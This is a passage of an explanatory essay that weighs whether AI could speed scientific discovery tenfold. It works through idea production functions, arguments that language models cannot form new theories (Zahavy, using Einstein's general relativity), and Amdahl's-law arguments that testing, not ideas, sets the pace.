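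Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth, about 35% a year, stayed fairly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The figure depends on whose spending is counted. The most conservative measure gives an eightfold fall, while Intel's spending alone gives a 347-fold fall. The version published in 2020 kept 18 as its main figure.

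The economists also looked at the United States as a whole, in case chips were a special case or new technologies kept the economy growing as each older one slowed down. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years, which meant the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. According to the blog Nintil, a later study found the same pattern outside the United States.

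The decline was not universal. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling steeply. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first and harder later. A new theory or tool might make ideas easier to find for a time, but their data cannot show whether one did.

These findings mean that a single increase in research effort, however large, speeds up progress only temporarily. But they do not refute the forecast of a fast take-off. Progress continued because research effort kept rising, and AI could raise that effort much faster than governments and companies have.

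### The idea production function

Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, a formula that relates research effort to progress:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, usually measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.
- *Ȧ/A* is the yearly growth rate of *A*.
- *S* is research effort, the effective number of researchers.
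- *α* is a constant that sets the scale.
- *λ* measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas at any given level of technology. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as many.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. A higher *β* means stronger diminishing returns.

Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and estimated *β* by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly rate of improvement. In the chip industry, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, so *β* is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy they found a *β* of 3.4. Chips needed many more researchers because they improved so fast, even though each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

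Suppose technology is growing by 1.5% a year when AI suddenly raises research effort a hundredfold and keeps it there. With *λ* at 1, growth jumps to 150% a year and then falls as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, the formula puts technology at (1 + 15*β*)^(1/*β*) times its starting level:

| | Weak diminishing returns (*β* = 0.2) | Strong diminishing returns (*β* = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology after ten years | 1,024 times the starting level | 3.2 times the starting level |
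| Years needed at the old pace | About 460 | About 78 |
| Yearly growth at the end | 37.5% | 2.9% |

Even with strong diminishing returns, a hundredfold rise in effort would produce almost 80 years' worth of progress in a decade. But about 35 years' worth would come in the first year, and by the end of the decade progress would be less than twice as fast as before. The formula leaves out the time experiments take, so it allows more progress in the first year than any laboratory could manage. Effort would have to keep rising to hold progress at ten times the old pace.

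MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of formula, with *λ* set to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and *β* set to 2.4. With these values, research effort would have to roughly double every year, rising 600- to 1,000-fold in total, to produce a century of progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because thinking cannot fully replace experiments and equipment. They don't raise it further because they think AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put huge amounts of thought into designing the rest. They add that fields needing few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could make up for slower ones.

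The apparently large margin depends on the shape of the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In that version, the ten-million-fold increase raises growth only about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that a century of discovery in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

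The data are not enough to choose between the two versions. American research effort rose 23-fold over about 80 years, and the forecast extends the same relationship to increases of a million-fold and more. The historical measure of effort also includes spending on equipment and materials, while AI on its own supplies only thought.

### Where new theories come in

The formula has a single *S* for all research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse add AI's work to it as if it came from additional human researchers, who can form new theories as well as run calculations and search the literature. People who see creativity as the bottleneck reject this step. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why the step matters. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse write that doing this by experiment would, in some ways, have taken millions of researcher-years.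 But all of that effort is on one task and adds no work on any other.

Suppose that research needs both new theories and other work, and that AI can do only the other work. The effect on *S* then depends on how far more of the other work can make up for a shortage of theories. If it can do so fairly well, *S* might rise with the square root of AI's contribution, so the ten-million-fold increase would raise *S* about 3,000-fold. That is still more than the simple model requires for a century of discovery in a decade, though less than the 10,000-fold required when the model allows for experiments. If research needs theories and other work in fixed proportions, *S* would not rise at all until people formed more theories. The simple forecast would therefore fail only if a shortage of new theories were close to an absolute limit on research.

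In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei includes creativity in the "intelligence" that powerful AI must have. An AI system that could not form new theories might then not qualify as powerful AI, and the 5 to 10 years in his forecast would not have begun. This definition makes the forecast consistent but leaves open whether a system that meets it will exist soon.

The essay contains a second, less direct reply. Most of the major discoveries Amodei lists are techniques, and he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner as saying that science depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". If so, AI could speed up much of biology without forming theories as deep as Einstein's. But the list also includes the germ theory of disease, a new theory that changed what doctors looked for.

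MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the AI systems of early 2025 did poorly on long, complex problems that required some creativity. But they see "no principled reason" why AI could not overtake the best humans in insight, intuition and creativity. An AI system could train for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics only five years old, or work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. It could also be an expert in many fields at once.

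These are good reasons to think AI can become more creative than people, but weaker reasons to expect it within a particular decade. Long training helps most when something can score each attempt, as a proof checker does in mathematics. There may be no quick way to score a new theory such as Galois's. And if every field eventually needs new theories to keep advancing, a shortage of them would leave no fast fields to make up for the slow ones.

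## The argument that new theories cannot be reached by recombination

Forecasts that AI will make a century of discoveries in a decade assume that it will do every kind of research, including forming new theories. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the fullest recent case that language models cannot form new theories. Zahavy (2026) calls the models "structurally incapable" of producing a new theory's starting assumptions, and uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as his example.

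The title refers to a diagram in a letter that Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952. As *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes it, Einstein put experience at the bottom of the diagram and held that no logical path leads from there to the basic principles of a theory. Scientists reach the principles by an intuitive jump, then use logic to work out what the principles imply.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

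Zahavy borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain them with a wet lawn:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Rain wets lawns and it rained last night, so the lawn is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
- **Induction** draws a rule from many cases. The lawn was wet after every rainy night, so rain wets lawns.
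- **Abduction** starts from a result and supplies a cause. The lawn is wet, so it probably rained. This can be wrong, because someone may have run a sprinkler.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction, since training compresses the patterns in their data, and are quickly mastering deduction, but he says they lack abduction. Inferring rain from a wet lawn is too easy an example of abduction, because everyone already knows that rain wets lawns. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

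Floridi and colleagues doubt that models perform even the easy kind. They think models only appear to do so, because the models learned from text in which people explain things. However, they report near-human scores on a test in which models pick the best explanation for events in a story. They believe models readily produce candidate explanations but do not check them against reality, while Zahavy thinks producing the right candidate is the hard part. If Floridi and colleagues are right, connecting a model to a laboratory or a proof checker would supply much of what is missing.

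### Why data gave Einstein little help

Some AI researchers, notably Jürgen Schmidhuber, think of discovery as compression, a search for the shortest rule that accounts for the observations. Zahavy replies that this cannot explain how general relativity was discovered, because Newton's theory of gravity already fitted almost every observation. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

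Mercury was the one known exception. The point in its orbit closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. The guess was sensible because the same reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846, after Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

Zahavy argues that a neural network trained on the astronomy of Einstein's day would have had almost no errors to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it toward a new theory of space and time. It might well have added the planet Vulcan too, since adding a planet is a smaller change than curving space. The best-known evidence for Einstein's theory, the bending of starlight by the sun, came from Arthur Eddington's expedition in 1919, four years after Einstein finished it.

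Zahavy credits a thought experiment instead. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the *equivalence principle*. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached this principle by deduction, because it was a premise, or by induction, because no data required it.

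### Eight years from the idea to the equations

Zahavy's timeline follows the work of the historian John Norton:

- **1907.** Johannes Stark commissioned a review of special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers moving at constant speed. While finishing it, Einstein had the idea of the falling observer, which he later called the happiest thought of his life.
- **1907 to 1912.** Einstein worked out that gravity should bend light and slow clocks. By 1912 he had a theory that covered only static gravity, meaning gravity that does not change over time.
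- **1912 to 1913.** Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. They came very close to the final equations. Then they checked whether these agreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak and static, and wrongly concluded that they did not. The mistake was in what they had assumed about static gravity. They dropped the right approach and published a different theory in 1913.
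- **1913 to 1915.** Einstein spent two years trying to justify the wrong equations. By the summer of 1915 he knew that they failed for Mercury and for rotation, and that his argument for their uniqueness was flawed.
- **November 1915.** Knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, Einstein went back to his earlier approach and sent the Prussian Academy a paper every week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on November 25, contained the final equations.

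Zahavy concedes that AI could have done much of this. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions. He also thinks current systems could in principle find a bad assumption, like the one about static gravity, by trying different subsets of the assumptions, and that AI could have noticed that existing theories contradicted each other.

These concessions allow a rough estimate of how much time AI would have saved. The mathematical search took a little over three of the eight years. If AI had done it instantly, the theory would have taken about five years, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. The speed-up could be larger, because some of the earlier work was also deduction. By 1913 Einstein had seven requirements for the new theory, and Zahavy says Einstein deduced from earlier results one of them, that gravity's own energy must produce gravity. Still,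 most of the time went on finding and developing the physical ideas, so this example favors the bottleneck view.

### Other arguments for the same conclusion

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion from philosophy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people arrive at theories by guessing at explanations and then criticizing and testing those guesses, not by deriving theories from observations. In a 2012 essay, he recalled seeing thousands of calendars, all for years that began with 19. The year 2000 did not surprise him, because he understood how calendars work. A system that only extended past patterns would have predicted another year beginning with 19.

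In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that most scientists do what he called normal science, which is solving puzzles within an accepted framework. When too many puzzles remain unsolved, the field enters a crisis, and a new framework may replace the old one. The new framework brings its own standards for what counts as a good problem or answer, so scientists cannot use the old standards to settle which framework is better.

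In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta applies this idea to AI systems that propose and rank research ideas. Such systems judge an idea by whether it fits established results or passes a simulated peer review, and a new framework would probably score badly on both. Even experiments may not show at first that a new framework is better. Hendrik Lorentz supposed that objects shrink as they move through an invisible medium, and his theory explained the known measurements of light about as well as Einstein's special relativity did. Einstein's theory proved more fruitful later, when it led to the equivalence of mass and energy.

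In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg focus on beliefs that run against the evidence, such as the Wright brothers' belief in powered flight. The brothers pursued it when most attempts had failed and eminent scientists thought it hopeless. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. Felin and Holweg argue that a model trained on the writing of the time would have repeated the experts' doubts. But some evidence favored flight, since birds fly and Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides by 1896. A model that weighed such facts, rather than counting opinions, could have supported attempting flight.

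Thomas Wolf's essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) is partly a reply to Amodei. Wolf wrote that AI companies were training excellent students, who answer questions set by others, and would get "yes-men on servers" rather than a country of geniuses. Copernicus, by contrast, had to ask whether everyone was wrong. Wolf wanted new tests that reward a model for challenging what it learned in training and for asking questions nobody has asked.

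The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), objects to relying on human knowledge at all. Djajadikerta quotes his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton called for AI that can "discover like we can", not AI that contains what people have already discovered. Sutton and David Silver argued in 2025 that breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, so AI must learn from its own experience.

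These critics disagree about what is missing, and so about how long the limit will last. Wolf blames how AI is trained and tested, which developers could change within a few years. Sutton expects machines to discover things once they learn from experience. Deutsch thinks a computer could do anything a brain can, but he also thinks nobody yet understands how people create explanations, so the wait could be long. Felin and Holweg see a more fundamental difference between human reasoning and AI that works by prediction. Kuhn was not writing about machines, and his point about standards also applies to human reviewers.

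Kuhn and Zahavy also disagree about where new theories come from. Kuhn says they usually follow a crisis. If so, AI could bring them sooner by finding the failures of old theories faster. Zahavy says Newton's theory of gravity faced no such crisis.

### A model of AI that only fills gaps

The economist Joshua Gans models a version of this limit mathematically in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025). He represents questions as points on a line, where neighboring questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists know the answers at some points. For a question between two known points, the uncertainty is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, where *X* is the distance between the two points and *d* is the distance to the nearer one. Beyond the last known point, the uncertainty is *d*, the distance to that point.

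Suppose researchers know what a drug does at doses of 10 mg and 50 mg. For a dose of 30 mg, the uncertainty is 20 × 20/40, or 10. A dose of 70 mg is also 20 mg from the nearest known point, but its uncertainty is 20, because researchers have evidence on only one side of it. At 100 mg, the uncertainty is 50.

Gans then adds an AI tool that answers perfectly between any two known points that are no farther apart than its range, but gives no help beyond the last known point. Gans assumes this limit, citing critics who regard language models as machines for rearranging existing text, so Gans's model is not evidence that AI cannot go beyond its data.

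It does show how scientists might respond if the limit were real. Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the last known point is worth *d* − *d*²/6*q*, where *q* is the greatest uncertainty at which people will still act on an answer. If the AI's range covers the whole distance, the discovery is worth *d*, because the AI then answers every question in between. Setting *q* to 1 and ignoring the cost of research gives these results:

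| Range of the AI | Best distance for the next discovery | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scientists ignore a weak AI. With a moderately good one they take smaller steps than before, so that the AI can fill the gap, and with a very good one they take larger steps. In this example, an AI with a range of 15 would make each discovery worth ten times as much as without AI, even though people would still make every discovery beyond the known points. An AI that cannot go beyond the data could therefore still bring a large gain.

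However, a new theory often involves something that is missing from existing records. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a physician who found that cholera deaths in London in 1849 fell with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting in low places. An AI trained on his records could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but Djajadikerta argues that it could not have identified a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

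The history of cholera is less clear-cut. John Snow suspected that water spread the disease, and in the 1850s he compared deaths among the customers of different water companies. He identified the route of infection decades before Robert Koch showed which bacterium was responsible. Snow needed a good guess and new data, but not a complete germ theory. An AI system that could choose what data to collect might have done the same.

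### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Zahavy's conclusion depends on two claims. The first is that models can only do induction and deduction, neither of which produces new premises. The second is that Einstein got his premise by simulating a physical experience, which language models cannot have.

The first step confuses how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. Prediction errors drive training, but a trained model can write down a hypothesis without any further training. A language model also trains on text, not on the positions of planets, and physicists' writings contain many arguments about contradictions, awkward assumptions and odd coincidences. The lack of error in Newton's predictions would not stop a model from learning to reason about those.

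"Incapable" is also too strong if taken literally, since a program that strung words together at random would eventually write the equivalence principle. The claim has to be that models produce such ideas too rarely or cannot recognise the good ones. Both are matters of degree, and models could improve at either.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, disputes the second step, arguing that physical experience may be one way to reach a new idea without being the only way. Farmer describes a model that received a diagram from research on gravitational waves and proposed that its central mathematical structure was one that astronomers also use to map mass in the universe. The model then verified the match. Farmer says that one such case can refute the claim that models can never do this, but doesn't show how often they succeed. The case is also an example of recombination, since both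 structures already existed, so it doesn't show that a model can form a new theory.

There are also reasons to doubt that physical experience was decisive in Einstein's case. The main evidence that it was is his own account of his thinking, and Gangloff points out that people often confidently misreport the causes of their own behavior. Newton's laws already implied that people falling together would feel no gravity among themselves. Einstein's contribution was to treat this familiar fact as a fundamental principle and extend it to light, which no simulation of falling, in the mind or in a computer, would have led him to do.

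*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* tests a small part of the jump directly. Researchers gave 14 models tables with a piece missing, and the models tended to fill the gap in the simplest way. The researchers then added rules that excluded the simplest answer and left only one correct structure, which the models had to build from elements not in the tables. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 159 of 162 such problems right. Two older models that answer without reasoning first, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, broke a rule almost every time.

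However, the researchers supplied both the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which of Newton's assumptions to give up. Researchers have begun to try a more direct test, in which they train a model only on text from before relativity and see whether it finds the theory.

### Contradictions as a signal

Scientists can sometimes see that something is wrong with their theories without new data. After 1905, physicists had special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light, and this conflicted with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that AI could flag contradictions of this sort, much as it finds bugs in computer code. He even accepts that proposing a field theory of gravity on the model of electromagnetism is basically a deduction. But he argues that finding an error is different from finding the right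 repair.

The conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity showed physicists where to look and ruled out Newton's theory as it stood, but it left several replacements possible. Physicists began working on new theories of gravity, and by 1913 one of them, Gunnar Nordström, had a consistent theory that agreed with special relativity. But it wrongly predicted that gravity would not bend light, and it was also wrong about Mercury's orbit.

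Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, an assumption with no place in classical physics. In their account, Planck imagined no physical experience and was responding to a purely mathematical failure, since classical theory implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. Historians such as Helge Kragh reject this account of his motive. Planck had fitted a formula to new measurements of infrared radiation and was looking for a theory that would explain it. Both accounts count against Zahavy's view that a jump needs physical simulation, but data play a much larger role in the historians' account.

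Balani and Panda still think language models cannot make such a jump, for a different reason. They argue that a system abandons a rule only if it loses physical energy when it makes errors. They have not tested this, but they do cite evidence of a real weakness. One model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% between two sets of problems, while its uncertainty barely changed. A system that cannot tell when it is wrong will struggle to notice that a theory is failing. But developers could address this with an outside program that checks for contradictions, and Balani and Panda do not show that energy has to be involved.

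They also report a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particle. This suggests that a theory which needs a jump at one time may be deducible a few decades later, so a system that could not jump might still reach such theories, but later. It does not show that Einstein could have done without a jump, because Feynman already knew the answer and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915.

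### Trial and error, and simulated worlds

Zahavy's argument applies less well to systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Zahavy answers that these systems, like AlphaEvolve, need fixed rules and a score, and Einstein had no such score.

Djajadikerta explains that a score is hard to find because science has no agreed rule for recognising the winning theory in advance, even though that theory may be very simple. Chess, by contrast, has simple rules and very complicated winning strategies. One possible rule for science is to prefer the simplest theory. A program called AI Feynman searches for the simplest equation that fits the data, and it recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Feynman's physics lectures, where earlier software had found 71. But people had already chosen the variables and cleaned the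 data. Simple theories can also be false, like J. J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it.

Gangloff adds that someone must decide what kind of thing to search for. AlphaEvolve searches for a better example of something already named in the problem statement. In 1936, by contrast, Alan Turing turned the activity of a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, the Turing machine. A program could have scored rival definitions of computation by how many useful theorems followed from them, but only after somebody had thought of defining computation.

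This is the best remaining argument for a creativity bottleneck, and it doesn't depend on whether a system has a body or is a language model, but it is a claim about existing systems. Human scientists have no perfect way to score theories either, so they use rough signs such as simplicity, agreement with other theories and surprising predictions that come true. A developer could reward a system for theories that show the same signs, although it might take years to find out whether the rewards had favored good theories.

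Zahavy does not think the limit is permanent. He proposes overcoming it with *world models*, which learn to simulate an environment. Google's Veo generates video in which an apple falls because apples usually fall. Google's Genie also lets a user or an AI agent act inside the simulated scene. A future version might let an agent cut an elevator's cable and see what happens, and such experiments could suggest new hypotheses. But a world model learns from recordings of the world or from existing physics, and it may learn only to predict. Djajadikerta describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that predicted orbits accurately without learning anything resembling a law of gravity.

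### How much a rare need for new theories would slow science

If the critics are right that only people can form new theories, AI's effect on the pace of discovery depends on how often science needs new theories. In a hypothetical field that gets a new theory every 50 years, scientists might spend 45 years working within the old theory and 5 forming the next one. If AI made the ordinary work ten times as fast, the cycle would take 9.5 years, a gain of about fivefold. Even if the ordinary work took no time, the gain would be only tenfold, because people would still need 5 years to form the new theory.

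Progress in the first years would be much faster than this average. If different fields were at different points in the cycle, nine in ten would be doing ordinary work when the AI arrived, and science as a whole would move about nine times as fast. As fields exhausted their existing theories, more of them would have to wait for new ones, until over half were waiting at any time. Discovery could therefore speed up for several years before a creativity bottleneck slowed it down.

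The 50-year cycle is only an illustration, and AI would probably shorten the wait for new theories too. If it cut the time to form a theory by three-eighths, as in the rough estimate for general relativity, the gain would rise from about 5 to about 6.6 times. The gain would also vary by field. Chemists can do a great deal with the theories they have, but doctors in the 1840s had no germ theory and could not have gone far by searching their records faster. It is hard to know which fields lack a theory they need now, because a missing theory is usually obvious only after someone has found it.

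## The argument that testing, not ideas, sets the pace

People who think testing sets the pace of discovery expect that an AI that generated endless combinations, or even new theories, would mostly lengthen the queue of untested ideas. They doubt that more good ideas would mean faster discovery, as much of the argument about recombination and new theories assumes.

In Patel's *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 podcast interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI had driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for the cost of communication. Scientists can now get thousands of candidate theories for a single problem. Tao said the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can reach a consensus on one paper in a few years, but not on a thousand new papers a day.

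Tao's main example was the astronomer Johannes Kepler. In the 1590s Kepler thought that the five regular solids, such as the cube, explained the spacing of the six known planets. To check this he needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades recording the planets' positions ten times more precisely than anyone before. The theory was off by about 10%. Kepler worked on the same data for years before he found that the orbits are ellipses. Patel compared him to a language model trying random relationships until one fits. Tao accepted that this can work, but only with an equal amount of verification, and thought Brahe deserved some of the credit.

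With too little data, scientists can't tell a lucky guess from a real law. Kepler's third law, which links a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, was based on six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the planets' distances based on the same six. Uranus and Ceres, both discovered afterward, fitted Bode's rule. Then astronomers found Neptune, which was far from where it should have been under the rule. Better reasoning about the six planets could not have replaced that observation.

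True theories can also fail their early tests. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes around the sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do shift, but too little for anyone to see at the time. When Copernicus revived the idea, his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's old system did. A quick automatic check would have rejected his theory. But most scientific ideas make predictions that a laboratory can test in days or months.

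### The arithmetic of a slow stage

Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a slow stage holds back a whole process. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Consider a ten-year project with two years of finding ideas and eight years of testing them:

| What AI speeds up | Finding ideas | Testing | Total | Speed-up |
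|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | None |
| Ideas become instant | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| Testing becomes 100 times as fast | 2 years | 0.08 years | 2.08 years | 4.8 times |
| Ideas become instant, testing 8 times as fast | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 times |

Finding ideas instantly would save only a fifth of the project's time. Much faster testing would save far more, but the project would still be less than five times as fast, because finding ideas would still take two years. Making the project ten times as fast would require speeding up both the search for ideas and the testing.

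People who expect a fast take-off must therefore assume that AI will make testing at least eight times as fast in a project like this one, or that better ideas will need far less testing. People who think testing sets the pace must assume that neither will happen. People who see creativity as the bottleneck must assume that testing is already fast, because a lack of creativity adds at most two years to a project with eight years of testing, whereas finding ideas takes up 96% of the project once testing takes only a month.

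The law shows how much a slow stage limits overall speed, but someone still has to find out which stage is slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula to argue that AI cannot speed up human thinking about novel problems. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to aviation, where airlines would have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If AI could remove perhaps 30% of the delay, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on chip design, uses a 20% share for generating designs, as in the ten-year project, but notes that the figure is illustrative and that real work does not run strictly in sequence.

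### How long testing takes

The geneticist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Making them a hundred times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time includes the 12 to 18 months a grant takes from submission to award, years of recruiting patients, many months of breeding mice with the right genes, and waits for ethics boards, lawyers and reviewers.

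Blekhman's 5% is a guess. In a small survey for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, but running the experiments took only about 20. The other 52 went on work such as analyzing data, writing and publishing. Blekhman's guess could still be right, since little of that time may have gone on hypotheses. But the survey suggests that much of what people call testing is desk work, which AI can help with. If all the desk work became instant, these projects would finish about 3.6 times as fast without any change to the experiments.

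The same study works through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are fixed, because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Making the desk work 100 times as fast cuts the project to about 12 months. Also making the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast cuts it to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. Nearly all the remaining time is the three fixed months, so the result is very sensitive to that number. With six fixed months, the gain would be about 5.6-fold.

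The factors of 100 and 25 come from the most impressive results on single tasks. Seven of the eight researchers surveyed thought they were too high for running experiments, and seven thought they were too high for generating hypotheses, which Tao considers nearly effortless. The researchers found large gains more plausible for writing and publishing papers. Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed only a doubling of speed for the AI of 2025.

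Some of the delay is administrative. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Journals could shorten that wait without any scientific advance, but a study of how patients are doing three months after treatment has to take at least three months.

### Four stages and human judgment

Economists have their own version of this dispute. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9% to economic output over ten years, and left out any effect on science because he thought large changes there unlikely in that time. Charles Jones considered what would follow if AI helped to raise growth to 10% a year. Agrawal and colleagues try to accommodate both views by dividing research into four stages. A team finds a question, forms an idea, designs something to test, and tests it. In their model, the number of successes per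 scientist is the product of four quantities:

- the chance of finding a question in a given period
- the chance of forming a usable idea once there is a question
- the chance that a test succeeds
- the number of tests a scientist can run in that period

Because the model multiplies these together, doubling any one of them doubles the output. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so a step that already succeeds often has little room to improve. Suppose a team finds a good question half the time, and then a usable idea half the time. An AI that always supplied both would raise output fourfold at most. If only one test in 1,000 succeeds, an AI that chose candidates well enough for one in ten to succeed would raise output a hundredfold. The largest possible gains therefore come from choosing what to test and from testing it faster. This fits Weitzman's view that possible ideas are plentiful and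 that developing them is the hard part.

Jones has since moved closer to Acemoglu. He calculates that automating all mental work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, even if machines did that work infinitely fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with *f* equal to one third.

Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep a role at every stage, because someone has to judge which surprises matter, which design best balances safety and effect, and what a result means. They describe a study of American judges deciding whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely. People compared the original and altered faces and said they differed in how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendants looked. This turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis that researchers could test. Current AI models can also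 describe photographs, so this step may not need a person for long.

AlphaFold is a better example. After its release, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the protein structures it predicted, because checking became more valuable once structures were easier to predict.

### Why proofs are faster to check than theories of nature

Checking has changed most in mathematics. A complete proof contains everything needed to judge whether it is correct, so a computer can check each step if someone writes the proof in a suitable programming language. The best known is Lean. Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow work for experts. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao wrote in June that AI was finishing nearly all the translation tasks in one of his projects within hours. A few weeks earlier, skilled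 volunteers had needed weeks for the same kind of task.

When results can be checked quickly, AI can succeed by making many attempts. In March, Tao put AI's success rate at 1% or 2% on any given Erdős problem, one of more than 1,000 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At 1%, a success takes about 100 attempts, which hardly matters if a computer can reject each failure in minutes. If each attempt needed a three-month experiment, and a laboratory could run only one at a time, 100 attempts would take 25 years.

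No computer can check a theory of nature in this way. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 in November 2026, responding to reports that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, pointed out that a theory can be mathematically perfect yet describe a universe other than ours. Physicists already have elaborate theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment to decide between them. An AI could add another theory, perhaps a better one, but physicists would still lack that experiment.

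AI could reject theories that contradict themselves or past measurements before anyone builds equipment to test them. But agreement with old data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, especially when an AI proposed the theory, because the answer may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tried many theories and published the one that fitted. The physicist would be more impressed by a numerical prediction that an AI made before anyone had the data.

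Physicists at Yale have found that AI is already very good at the parts of physics with definite answers, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* They and their colleagues examined 250 answers that standard tests had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. The rest were marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions and bad grading. One of the physicists, John Sous, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He is less sure about the earlier stage, when physicists have to build a model to explain something confusing they have seen.

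Even in mathematics, Tao argues, after a proof is generated and verified, people still have to digest it, which means understanding it and being able to use it elsewhere. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he compares AI to the first cars, which clogged roads built for horses. He likens journals and conferences to those roads and wants separate channels for machine work, such as libraries of rough proofs that people could later refine. By September he was also worried about the supply of good open problems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that AI was using them up, and that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ones because even a rumor could set off a rush to solve them.
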